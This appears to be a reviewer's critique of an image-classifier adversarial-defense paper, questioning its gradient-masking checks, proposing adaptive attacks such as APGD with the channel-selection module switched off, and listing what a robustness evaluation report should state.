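The paper's appendix reports three sensible checks for gradient masking: accuracy falls with more PGD steps, it falls with a larger perturbation limit, and Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks. A defense can pass all three and still mask its gradients. The appendix also presents the consistent gap between the two networks as PGD gets stronger as evidence against masking. But PGD could equally be overstating the gap by a similar amount at every strength, and in the main results the gap shrinks from 9.50 points to 3.00 when AutoAttack replaces PGD.

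None of the reported attacks takes the module into account. Its channel selection includes random noise, and the paper doesn't state whether the noise stays on during testing. If it does, the attack needs EOT. The selection also divides each channel's score by 0.1 and passes the result through a sigmoid. Without noise, a score of 2 becomes 20, where the computed gradient vanishes as it did in the defense with error-correcting codes. PGD then has no gradient to indicate that a change in the image might deselect the channel, although deselecting it would double its strength in the example above.

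The simplest adaptive test would run APGD on the same network with the module off, then classify the resulting images with the module on. This worked against the neural ODE and CrossMax. A second test would keep the module on but use a smoother selection in the backward pass, dividing by 1 instead of 0.1, with the CW or DLR loss. Running both tests and combining their results with the existing AutoAttack results, image by image, would take less computation than AutoAttack did.

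Until someone runs such tests, the results support a modest gain on CIFAR-10 over a weak baseline, mostly from the new training losses. The 1.83-point gain on Tiny-ImageNet depends less on the choice of attack, but the paper reports no test there with the module off and doesn't specify which images it used.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a gain if the report gives:

- the dataset split, image size and number of images attacked, and which images served to choose checkpoints and settings
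- the distance and the limit, with the largest change and the range of colour values measured on the saved images
- clean and robust accuracy for both models, and clean accuracy for the same network without adversarial training
- the baseline's architecture, training data, length of training and checkpoint rule, with the best published result for a similar model
- the version, loss, step size, steps and restarts of every attack, and the image-by-image worst case for each model
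- an attack designed for the new component, including images made with that component switched off
- for a randomised defense, the number of draws per gradient, the rule for counting a success, and clean accuracy under the same rule
- results over several training seeds, with the number of images that only one of the two models gets right
- the code, the weights and the attacked images, so that someone else can run the next attack
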